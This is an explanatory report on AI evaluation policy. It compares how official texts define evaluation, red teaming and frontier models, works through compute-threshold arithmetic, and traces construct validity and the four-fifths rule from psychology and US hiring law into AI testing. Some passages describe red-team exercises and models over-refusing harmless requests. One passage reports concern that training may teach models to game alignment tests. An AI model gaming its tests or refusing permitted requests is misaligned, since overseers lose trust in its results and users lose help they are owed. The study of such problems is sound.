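The other defence is that an open procedure makes a rule legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept it even if they would have chosen differently. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* lists the World Trade Organization's six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", which concerns the participation of poorer countries. Most of these concern fair treatment, although under the principle of effectiveness, standards should also respond to scientific developments.

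Legitimacy matters most for choices that can't be settled by evidence. Suppose the shoe shop can set its refund agent either to wrongly refuse 2% of honest customers or to pay 5% of fraudulent claims. Researchers can measure the two error rates, but they have no special authority to decide which error is worse. Customers and shop owners should have a say, and a committee that includes both is a sensible place to negotiate. That doesn't give the committee any special authority on statistical questions, such as whether ten runs give a more precise score than three. If one clause of a standard covers both questions, the members' agreement is a good reason to accept the choice between errors but almost no reason to accept the statistics.

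## Do official documents mean the same thing by evaluation, red teaming and frontier model?

Official texts use "evaluation", "red teaming" and "frontier model" differently. If a contract requires a supplier to "evaluate and red team any frontier model before release", the supplier and the buyer could each consult an official text and still disagree about which models the clause covers and what tests it requires. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline of a future standard, acknowledges that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with its use in other fields.

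### Evaluation: a set of questions or a whole investigation?

The International Network's guide defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". A footnote adds that others use the word for the overall testing activity. An institute that runs three sets of questions on one model has carried out three evaluations by the guide's definition, but one by the other.

The guide also calls human uplift studies evaluations, though they don't fit its own definition because they give tasks to people as well as to a model.

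NIST uses "evaluation" more broadly than the Network does. When it announced AI 800-2, it described automated benchmarks as "a particular type of evaluation". The 2025 outline defines evaluation as determining, by a documented method, how far something meets chosen criteria. Testing is one way to do this, and a test must follow a specified, repeatable procedure. If the shoe shop interviews its staff about whether the refund agent saves them work, it is evaluating the agent in NIST's sense but not testing it. The interviews are not an evaluation in the Network's sense.

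The EU's Code defines a model evaluation by its purpose. Samwald and colleagues call it a "systemic risk assessment technique" that companies can use at any stage of the assessment. That wording alone would also cover a web search for past accidents, which the Code treats as a separate step. The methods the Code lists elsewhere, such as question sets and red teaming, make the meaning clearer. Even a careful test of how well a model translates poetry would not count, because it has nothing to do with systemic risk.

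| Text | Date and legal status | What "evaluation" means |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | July 2025; voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act | A technique for assessing systemic risk |
| NIST outline | July 2025; proposal for a voluntary standard | Any documented judgement of how far something meets chosen criteria |
| NIST AI 800-2 | January 2026; voluntary draft | A category that includes automated benchmarks |
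| Network's guide | July 2026; voluntary | A set of tasks for a model |

### Which models are frontier models?

The AI Act requires evaluation only of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so those models have to be identified. One way is to compare a model with its rivals. The Network's guide describes frontier models as those with "cutting-edge capabilities", and the AI Act refers to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A relative definition doesn't need updating as models improve, but a model that is as dangerous as before can drop out of the category when a competitor releases a better one.

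Article 51 of the Act therefore adds a numerical threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, uses the same figure to define a "frontier model".

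Another approach is to define models by whether they can do something dangerous. The 2023 order also defined a "dual-use foundation model", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model met this definition even if safeguards stopped users from using the dangerous abilities.

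President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and signed another, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in June 2026. It creates a category called "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order sets no threshold itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, but it gave agencies until August 1 to set one.

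#### How to calculate training computation

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then takes about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

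Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's.

| Text | Date and legal status | Term and definition | Does the example model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Dual-use foundation model: tens of billions of parameters and dangerous abilities; reporting threshold of 10²⁶ | Only if it performs well at dangerous tasks; below the reporting threshold |
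| AI Act | July 2024; binding law | Model with systemic risk: high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| SB 53 | September 2025; binding state law | Frontier model: more than 10²⁶ | No |
| 2026 US order | June 2026; binds agencies, voluntary for developers | Covered frontier model: result of a classified cyber test | Outsiders can't tell |
| Network's guide | July 2026; voluntary | Frontier model: cutting-edge capabilities | Depends on its rivals |

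The formula leaves some choices to the person using it. Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Someone who mistakenly entered all 1 trillion parameters would get 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above both.

Both laws also count the computation used to fine-tune a model after its first long training run. The AI Act's introductory recitals add the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't mention.

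#### Why legislators use a number they can check

Research gives some support for using computation as a guide to capability. *Scaling laws* describe how a model's performance varies systematically with quantities such as its size, its data and the computation used to train it. But they don't identify a point at which models become dangerous, and the EU's and California's thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Each threshold is an administrative convention, like a minimum driving age. Age is an imperfect guide to how well someone drives, but officials can check it more easily than they can check judgement.

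Computation is easy to check in a similar way. The company can estimate it before training starts, and under the AI Act it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. An inspector can then compare the figure with the hardware. If the company in the example used 16,000 chips that each completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would take about 65 days. A report of only 3 × 10²⁴ operations would account for about five of those days, and the company would have to explain the rest. Most universities and small firms also fall below the threshold, since the example run would cost about $50 million at $2 per chip per hour.

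A capability test measures something closer to the danger, but its result depends on elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out what the model can do, and a company that wants to avoid extra duties has little reason to do this well. The test also needs a working model, and outsiders can't check it if it's classified. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American scheme could miss important models if developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

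The case against computation thresholds is that computation is only loosely linked to danger, and the link changes over time. Suppose that each year better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability. Three years from now, a company could then match a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today with one that takes 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

Improvements after training matter too. If elicitation is equivalent to five times the training computation, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵. Five times is the low end of the range the British institute has cited. Specialised models are another difficulty, and the 2023 American order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

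These objections are strong against a threshold meant to measure danger, but weaker against one that only selects models for closer review, which is roughly how the AI Act uses its threshold. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can designate a model that hasn't crossed it, and can also change the threshold itself. California's threshold is fixed until legislators amend the law, though a state department has to recommend updates every year.

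### What counts as red teaming?

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term "red teaming" to the military and cybersecurity, where it meant an effort to uncover problems in a plan, an organisation or a technical system. A red team that tries to break into a company's network can usually tell whether it has succeeded. With a language model, the attack may be an ordinary conversation and the flaw may be an insulting answer, so somebody has to decide which answers count as flaws.

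The 2023 US order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It added that dedicated teams usually do this testing, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. The definition is much broader than a search for security holes, because the flaws include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as the risk of misuse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) counts eight mentions of red teaming in the order.

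NIST's online glossary still uses part of the order's definition, though the order is no longer in force. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* repeats the definition's first sentence but not the examples. A reader who relied on the glossary alone could reasonably think that "flaws and vulnerabilities" meant only security problems.

In February 2024, the think tank IAPS asked NIST to define and distinguish different types of AI red teaming (*Response to NIST RFI*, 2024). NIST's guidance on generative AI, published that July, lists four types, based on whether the attackers are members of the public, specialists, a mixture of the two, or people working with an AI. The types don't specify what the attackers are looking for, so a search for racist jokes and a search for bomb-making advice could both be "expert" red teaming. NIST places red teaming, which began in the military,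 under "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups and field tests.

NIST's later ARIA pilot defined red teaming more narrowly by requiring human testers, but more broadly in what counted as a success. Testers of an application for discussing television series could succeed by getting it either to give away the plot or to withhold harmless information about the actors' other shows. Most people would call the second failure unhelpfulness rather than a vulnerability.

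Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adversarial testing" of models with systemic risk but doesn't define the phrase. In the Code, red teaming is one method of adversarial testing. An appendix on security also uses the term for frequent attempts to find gaps in the company's network and physical access controls. The Code's glossary has no entry for red teaming to separate the two meanings.

ISO and IEC could settle some of this with their draft standard on red teaming, 42119-7. Its published scope lists definitions first, but the public summary doesn't give any. The summary refers to "attack vectors", or routes of attack, and to all types of AI system, which leaves open whether a biased answer would count as a finding.

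| Text | Date and legal status | Who attacks? | Do developers cooperate? | What counts as a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Usually a dedicated team | Often | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour, limitations, risks of misuse |
| NIST glossary | Online reference; no legal force | Not specified | Often | Flaws and vulnerabilities |
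| NIST guidance on generative AI | July 2024; voluntary | The public, specialists, both, or people with AI | Often | Inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs |
| AI Act, "adversarial testing" | July 2024; binding law | Not specified | The developer is responsible for the testing | Systemic risks |
| EU Code, safety chapter | July 2025; voluntary | Not specified | The developer arranges it | Systemic risks; in the security appendix, gaps in access controls |
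| NIST ARIA pilot | November 2025; describes one programme | Human testers | They submit the application | Forbidden content, or refusal to give permitted content |
| Network's guide | July 2026; voluntary | People or programs | Not specified | Vulnerabilities |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Registered April 2025; draft of a voluntary document | No public definition | No public definition | No public definition |

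### One exercise under several definitions

Before release, the company with the 400-billion-parameter model has a second language model write 10,000 messages that try to make the new model judge job applicants by their ethnicity. Staff read the answers and find discrimination in 300 of them. Nobody tests for hacking or weapons.

- *The 2023 US order*: this is red teaming. Discriminatory outputs are one of its examples, and it says only that dedicated teams "most often" do the work.
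- *NIST's guidance on generative AI*: this probably counts, as a joint effort by people and an AI.
- *The ARIA pilot*: this isn't red teaming, because no human tester attacks the model.
- *The AI Act*: this contributes to the required adversarial testing only if the company has identified discrimination as a systemic risk of its model. The Code names non-discrimination among the examples to consider, but not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.
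- *The Code's security appendix*: this doesn't count, because nobody tries to get into the company's network or buildings.

The company could therefore truthfully say it had red teamed its model and still have most of its European testing to do. In California, the model would be too small for SB 53's frontier model duties to apply. Under the contract with the vague clause, the buyer might expect specialists to have spent weeks trying to extract dangerous information, while the supplier could cite the 10,000 messages. A clause would protect the buyer better if it specified who attacks, what access they have, how long they spend and which results count as failures.

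Different definitions also make results hard to compare. The automated attack succeeded 3% of the time. If 20 specialists held 1,000 conversations with the same model, adapting their approach as they went, and succeeded in 120, their rate would be 12%. A reader who saw the two figures in reports on different models might conclude that one model was four times safer.

Even with the same attackers, the ranking can depend on what counts as a failure. Suppose testers hold 100 hostile conversations with the television application. It reveals spoilers in 10 and withholds harmless information in another 15. After the developer adds a stricter filter, the application reveals spoilers in 4 of the next 100 conversations and withholds harmless information in another 30. The failure rate has fallen from 10% to 4% if only spoilers count, but it has risen from 25% to 34% by the ARIA pilot's definition,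 which also counts withheld harmless information.

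## What happened when psychological testing wrote its idea of validity into standards and law?

The term *construct validity* came to AI testing from American psychology, where a committee coined it in the early 1950s while writing standards for mental tests. Tests of intelligence, personality and opinion had spread through schools, hospitals, prisons and companies, and people with no training in psychology were using them. The American Psychological Association (APA) worried about misuse and its own reputation. Within 25 years, a version of the APA's advice had become part of the employment policy that federal officials enforced.

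### Advice without a required method

The APA set up its Committee on Test Standards in 1950, with Lee Cronbach, an expert on the mathematics of testing, as chair. In 1906, an earlier APA committee had refused to fix the content or form of tests, because it wanted researchers to try many versions and let the worthless ones disappear. Cronbach's committee quoted that view in its *Technical Recommendations for Psychological Tests and Diagnostic Techniques* (1954). The committee graded its recommendations as essential, very desirable or desirable, and asked test makers to report their evidence. But it did not prescribe one way to validate a test, because it thought standards should not "stifle growth" in a developing field.

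The committee settled at least one disagreement out of public view. *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) describes a dispute between Cronbach and Gordon Allport, a leading personality psychologist. Cronbach's draft criticised Allport's questionnaire, the Study of Values, for treating answers to rather arbitrary questions as signs of deep traits such as religiousness. Allport, who was about to publish a new edition, obtained an early copy of the draft and protested. The final report left out the criticism, so readers could not tell that the committee's chair had doubts about a test by a former APA president.

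The American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the body now called the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) published a companion text on school tests in 1955. According to *History of the Standards*, all three organisations replaced both documents with a joint text in 1966. They have revised it together since, and it is now titled *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*.

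| Edition | How it treats validity |
|---|---|
| 1954 | Four types: content, predictive, concurrent and construct |
| 1966 and 1974 | Three types: content, criterion-related and construct |
| 1985 | One concept, with three categories of evidence |
| 1999 | Support for a particular interpretation and use of scores, from five sources of evidence |
| 2014 | Much the same, with fairness now a foundation alongside validity and reliability |

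The 2014 edition is still current. It gives more attention to workplace tests and new technology, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, and has been free to read since 2021. In June 2024 the three organisations appointed a committee to revise it (AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024)), and AERA was still inviting comments at its 2026 meeting. The Standards still leave much to the tester. The California State Personnel Board describes them as a frame of reference and says that evaluating a test should depend heavily on professional judgement.

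### From three kinds of validity to one

Suppose the shoe shop is hiring people to handle refunds and wants to give applicants a written test. Under the 1966 or 1974 edition, it could look for three kinds of validity:

- *Content validity*: the questions represent the work, for instance because they come from real refund cases.
- *Criterion-related validity*: the scores agree with a separate measure of performance, such as the number of mistakes people make in their first three months.
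- *Construct validity*: the test measures a trait that the job requires but that nobody can observe directly, such as patience.

Patience is the hardest case, because the shop has no perfect measure of it to compare with the test. For such cases, Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that researchers set out a *nomological network*, a theory that links the trait to other traits and to observable behaviour. Patient people should stay calm when someone interrupts them and should receive fewer complaints, but they need not have a larger vocabulary. If the scores fit these predictions, they support both the test and the theory. If they don't, either the test or the theory could be wrong, and the scores alone won't show which.

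Because there were three kinds of validity, a test maker whose scores didn't predict performance could still argue that the questions resembled the job. Robert Guion, an industrial psychologist, complained in 1980 that people treated the three kinds as separate ways to justify a test.

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service made the best-known case for treating validity as a single concept in 1989. He defined it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw and the actions they take based on test scores. He also named two general threats to validity. *Construct under-representation* means the test leaves out part of what it should measure, as a refund test would if it had no angry customers. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means scores also depend on something else, such as how well applicants understand complicated instructions.

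Messick wanted testers to consider the social consequences of testing too. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) suggest in *The History of Educational Measurement* that the civil rights movement and the war on poverty partly explain this emphasis, which Cronbach shared. In 1997, James Popham agreed that consequences matter but objected that calling them "validity" confuses the accuracy of a score with the merits of a policy.

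The 1999 edition took a middle position, in which a bad consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement. If people whose first language isn't English fail the shop's test because its instructions are complicated, and the job involves little reading, the test is at fault. If they fail because they lack a skill the job requires, whether the shop should offer training is a question of policy.

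#### A validity argument for the shop's test

In a series of papers starting in 1992, Michael Kane turned the single concept of validity into a procedure. The tester writes down every inference that leads from an applicant's answers to the final decision, then checks each one. Suppose the shop plans to hire anyone who scores at least 30 out of 40 because it believes they can handle refunds without supervision.

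| Inference | What the shop assumes | Evidence it could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect the quality of the answers | Two managers mark the same papers separately |
| Generalisation | Applicants would do about as well on 40 similar questions | Applicants take two versions of the test |
| Extrapolation | People who do well on paper also do well with customers | The shop compares scores with mistakes at work |
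| Decision | 30 is a sensible pass mark | The shop weighs the cost of mistakes against the cost of rejecting capable people |

The shop tests this by hiring every applicant for three months. The managers agree on 95% of the marks, and 90% of applicants get the same result on both versions. But people with high scores make as many mistakes as people with low ones, so the argument fails at extrapolation. Adding questions would only strengthen generalisation, which was already sound. The shop needs a different kind of question, perhaps a role play with a difficult customer.

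Kane's procedure doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It also depends on people stating their claims honestly, since a shop that claimed only that its applicants "know the refund policy" could skip the hardest check.

#### Borsboom's dissent

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the whole approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This makes validity a property of the test that doesn't depend on how people interpret or use the scores, just as a thermometer still measures temperature when a nurse misreads it.

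Correlations can't establish validity in this sense. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but measuring children's feet doesn't measure their vocabulary.

If the shop only wants to predict mistakes, a test that does so is useful even if no single trait called patience causes the scores. But the cause matters when conditions change. A test that predicted mistakes only because older applicants scored higher and made fewer mistakes might stop working if the shop recruited students. The 2014 Standards follow Messick and Kane in tying validity to interpretation and use, so the profession has officially adopted one side of a debate that researchers have not settled.

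### The Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but allowed "professionally developed" ability tests. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a test that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be illegal if it isn't related to the job, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Employers then needed to know how to show that a test was job-related, and by the end of 1976 federal agencies had published two different sets of guidelines for doing so.

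In August 1978, four agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on a single text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. More than 200 organisations and individuals had commented on the draft, according to EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. An employer whose selection procedure has an "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group normally has to change the procedure or validate it. To validate it, the employer can use a criterion-related, content or construct study, the same three kinds as in the 1974 Standards. The agencies treated the three as distinct, so a content study can justify a typing test for a typist, for example, but not a test of "judgment".

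The drafters wanted the Guidelines to reflect accepted professional methods, and the APA called them "a major step forward". But some questions had no agreed answer. Psychologists and employers objected that professionals had discredited the concept of test fairness. The agencies acknowledged a "serious debate" but still told employers to study fairness wherever technically feasible. They treated construct validity as relatively new in hiring and said they might accept other evidence for it as methods developed.

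Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose the shop's refund test produces these results:

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| B | 50 | 14 | 28% |

The ratio is 28/40, or 0.70, so the shop would normally have to justify its test. If it had hired two more people from group B, that group's rate would have been 32% and the ratio exactly 0.80, which is just high enough.

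With so few applicants, the rule raises many false alarms. If everyone in both groups had the same 34% chance of being hired, one group's rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's about four times in ten. With large numbers, the rule can miss real differences. A national chain that hired 40% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 34% of 10,000 from another would pass with a ratio of 0.85, although the gap is nearly nine standard errors. The result also depends on whether the rule is applied to passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 92% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, well above four-fifths, but the second group fails four times as often.

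Some employers and professionals wanted a test of statistical significance instead of the four-fifths rule, while some civil rights groups thought the rule permitted unlawful discrimination. The EEOC and its partners replied that most employers hire too few people for significance tests to be the main method. They kept the rule as a "rule of thumb" for finding cases that deserve attention. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers.

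### How the Guidelines fell behind

The 1985 Standards adopted a single concept of validity, seven years after the agencies had built their Guidelines around three. In 2024 the Code of Federal Regulations still referred employers to the 1974 edition of the Standards. It also provided for agencies to evaluate new approaches "as they become accepted by the psychological profession", so an employer could in principle use a newer one. But the technical and record-keeping rules still covered only the three old kinds of study, so an employer with a single validity argument had to divide its evidence among them.

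Psychologists noticed the gap, and Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, reviewed later work on the four-fifths rule, measures of job performance and pass marks. One advantage of leaving the text unchanged was that employers and courts could rely on the same rules for decades. The EEOC was still explaining in *Title VII and AI* (2023) how existing requirements might apply to hiring tools that use AI.

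The Guidelines may now disappear for reasons that have little to do with psychology. In June 2026, Justice Department lawyers declared them unlawful and unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Their main objection is that the Guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion treats aptitude tests as presumptively job-related and requires an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The lawyers also criticise the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

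The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC proposed withdrawing the Guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC appears not to have completed the withdrawal by early December, and its decision would not bind the other agencies. The Labor Department's copy was still in the federal code a week after the Justice Department's opinion (eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*). If the withdrawal goes ahead, federal enforcement will stop relying on an outdated theory of validity and use a test that requires hardly any such theory.

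### How the vocabulary reached AI testing

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought construct validity into the debate about algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many harms come from a mismatch between an abstract quality, such as a person's risk of committing a crime, and the data that stand in for it. In 2025 Wallach and colleagues extended the argument in a paper whose title calls the evaluation of generative AI a "social science measurement challenge". They separate four levels, which for the shop's refund agent would be:

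- *background concept*: everything people might mean by "good service"
- *systematised concept*: an exact definition, such as "grants the refunds that our policy allows and refuses the others"
- *measurement instrument*: the 200 test requests and the scoring code
- *measurements*: the resulting scores

Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. A manager who thinks good service includes politeness disagrees with the definition, not the scoring code. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish an evaluation criterion, such as correctness, from the metric that quantifies it. They warn that people who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric is appropriate.

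Official guidance now includes some of this. CAISI's draft starts with the construct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes into more detail, instructing evaluators to define the construct precisely, state which aspects they exclude, measure its components separately and compare the benchmark with others like it. These steps address both of Messick's threats to validity.

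But the Network's members explain construct validity as whether an evaluation measures what it claims to measure. Their guide leaves out the interpretation of results, which is what testers validate in Messick's and Kane's view. The members' explanation is closer to Borsboom's view than to the 2014 Standards, though it omits his demand for a causal account.

### Are models enough like people?

Psychologists developed much of their theory by comparing large numbers of people. One of its central quantities is the reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers:

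reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose a benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of four points. Among a wide range of models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 400/(400 + 16), or 0.96. Among the leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of only three points, it is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. The benchmark therefore ranks the strongest models poorly, even though it separates strong models from weak ones very well. Reliability drops in a similar way when a school test is given only to top pupils, but next year's pupils will be much like this year's, while the leading models may be different within months. Clauser and colleagues add that psychologists may rely on this coefficient as much because of their field's history as because it is useful, so AI evaluators shouldn't adopt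 it just because it is standard elsewhere.

The small number of models also limits criterion-related studies. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and performance at work. With 200 employees, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.42, but with 22 models, the number in NIST's study of benchmark statistics, it runs from −0.14 to 0.64, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. This interval is probably still too narrow, because models from one company often share data and design and so are not fully independent.

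Such correlations are harder to interpret because newer models tend to be better at most things. Scores in chemistry and poetry may therefore rise together even if neither skill depends on the other. A researcher could compare only models of similar general ability, but would then have even fewer of them.

Tests for people also rely on background knowledge about people. Someone who passes a difficult law exam can almost certainly read a simple contract, and employers have seen enough lawyers to know roughly what a pass means. A model trained on huge amounts of text, including exam questions and sample answers, might pass the exam and still make mistakes with the contract that no lawyer would. Human candidates practise on old papers too, but on far fewer. The evidence that passing predicts good work by people therefore doesn't apply to models.

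It is even harder to define the system being tested. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to specify the model's version, settings, tools and computing budget. A validity study of an agent with web access may not apply to the same agent without it.

In other ways, models are easier to study than people. An evaluator can put the same question to a model a thousand times without the model remembering it, and can change one word or remove one tool to see the effect. With enough access, researchers can also retrain a model on different data. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of textbook problems but only 50% of equally difficult new ones. If retraining it without the textbooks cuts the first score to 50% and leaves the second unchanged, memorised material had raised the first score. Borsboom asked for this kind of causal evidence, which psychologists can rarely get from people.

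### Which lessons survive?

Kane's procedure transfers well because it doesn't require a large population. The shop can check the scoring of its refund agent by reading transcripts, and check generalisation by adding new requests. To check extrapolation, it could let the agent propose refunds for real customers while staff approve each one. A three-month study would be reasonable for a hiring test, but it might outlast the model version being studied, so a short trial that the shop can repeat after each update would be better.

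Messick's two threats to validity are just as useful for AI. In the July 2025 joint test, agents looked safe in Farsi because they were clumsy. This is construct-irrelevant variance, since a lack of skill affected a result meant to measure safety, and the testers did not need a large sample of models to recognise it.

The Guidelines followed the professional standards of their day for good reason, and left room for new methods. But they also set separate technical and record-keeping rules for each kind of validity, which kept the three-part view in use long after the profession had dropped it. The EU's Code has its own three-part division into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It doesn't yet set detailed requirements for each part, so regulators could still change the division fairly easily if researchers found a better one.

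## Do numbers stand in for trust in the testing of AI?

The four-fifths rule for hiring tests is crude, but an official who applies it can point to the arithmetic when an employer complains of unfair treatment. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that public bodies often adopt strict rules of calculation for this kind of protection. Officials give up some discretion when they lack the standing to resist powerful outsiders who can attack their judgement. Experts can rely on their own opinion if outsiders trust them or can't challenge them.

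If Porter is right, a body that writes an official method for testing AI may include a number more because its own position is weak than because the science supports the number.

### The Army engineers and their dams

One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. Congress decides which projects to pay for, and its members like projects in their own districts. In 1927 Congress ordered the Corps to study the country's major river basins, and the resulting reports gave some figures for benefits and costs, according to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required a formal comparison of the two. Porter described the act as Congress's attempt "to control its own bad habits".

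Early in the century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so there was little need for a standard method. Porter's *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that this changed in about 1940, when electricity companies and railroads began to contest the numbers. The Corps also clashed with other federal agencies that had their own water projects, such as the Bureau of Reclamation. The agencies tried to negotiate common rules and, when that failed, turned to economic theory for principles that no agency could dismiss as a rival's habit. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, stresses that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists became involved.

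A strict rule still leaves choices to the person who applies it. Suppose a dam must bring benefits worth more than its cost. It costs $100 million and brings benefits of $6 million a year for 50 years. Analysts discount future benefits because a dollar in 2070 is worth less than a dollar today. The benefits are worth about $170 million at a discount rate of 2.5% but about $95 million at 6%, so whether the dam passes depends on the rate the analyst chooses.

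Pressure can also distort the figures. In *Investigation Of Army Corps Finds System-wide Abuses, Industry Bias*, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, summarised an investigation that found many of the Corps's economists thought its analyses favoured large construction projects. Some employees' jobs could depend on whether they found new projects justified. But the calculations still mattered. *The Political Economy of Pork*, a statistical study of proposed Corps projects, found that congressional influence imposed significant costs, but that economic efficiency and fairness also played a large part in the decisions.

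### What measuring does to the thing measured

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, studied the growth of auditing in Britain in *The Audit Society* (1997). Inspecting work directly is expensive, so auditors often check an organisation's own system for checking its work, which Power called "control of control". This gives the organisation a reason to produce records that auditors can inspect. A hospital, for example, could improve its hygiene records without making its wards any cleaner.

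The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens examined a more basic step in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998). Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts of one thing, such as money or points, so that people can compare them. It makes large decisions manageable, but it can leave out what some people care about most. Espeland had studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded the land of the Yavapai, who refused to put a price on it. People also change what they do to suit a measure. After a magazine began to rank American law schools partly by their students' admission-test scores, schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high scores.

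A law school has to persuade better students to come, but an AI developer can train its model directly on material that resembles the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the tests of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). Keeping test data secret, as NIST does in AITE, stops developers from training on the exact questions but not on similar ones.

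### What Porter's thesis predicts for AI

If Porter is right, weak or contested agencies will bind themselves to numerical rules, while trusted evaluators will give opinions. Scores alone are poor evidence for this, because any benchmark produces them, whoever runs it. Britain's institute and its American counterpart both publish scores, though the American one is in a much weaker position. A better test is whether an agency has set a rule in advance for turning scores into a verdict.

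The cut-offs for training computation in EU and Californian law fit the prediction. A company could argue for years about whether its model has "high-impact capabilities", but it has less room to dispute a count of operations. The American order of June 2026 also fits, since it leaves the choice of "covered" models to the head of an intelligence agency, who relies on a classified test that outsiders can't examine. But legislators also had a practical reason to choose computation, because companies can estimate it before training begins. These cases therefore support Porter only weakly.

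### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

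| Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|
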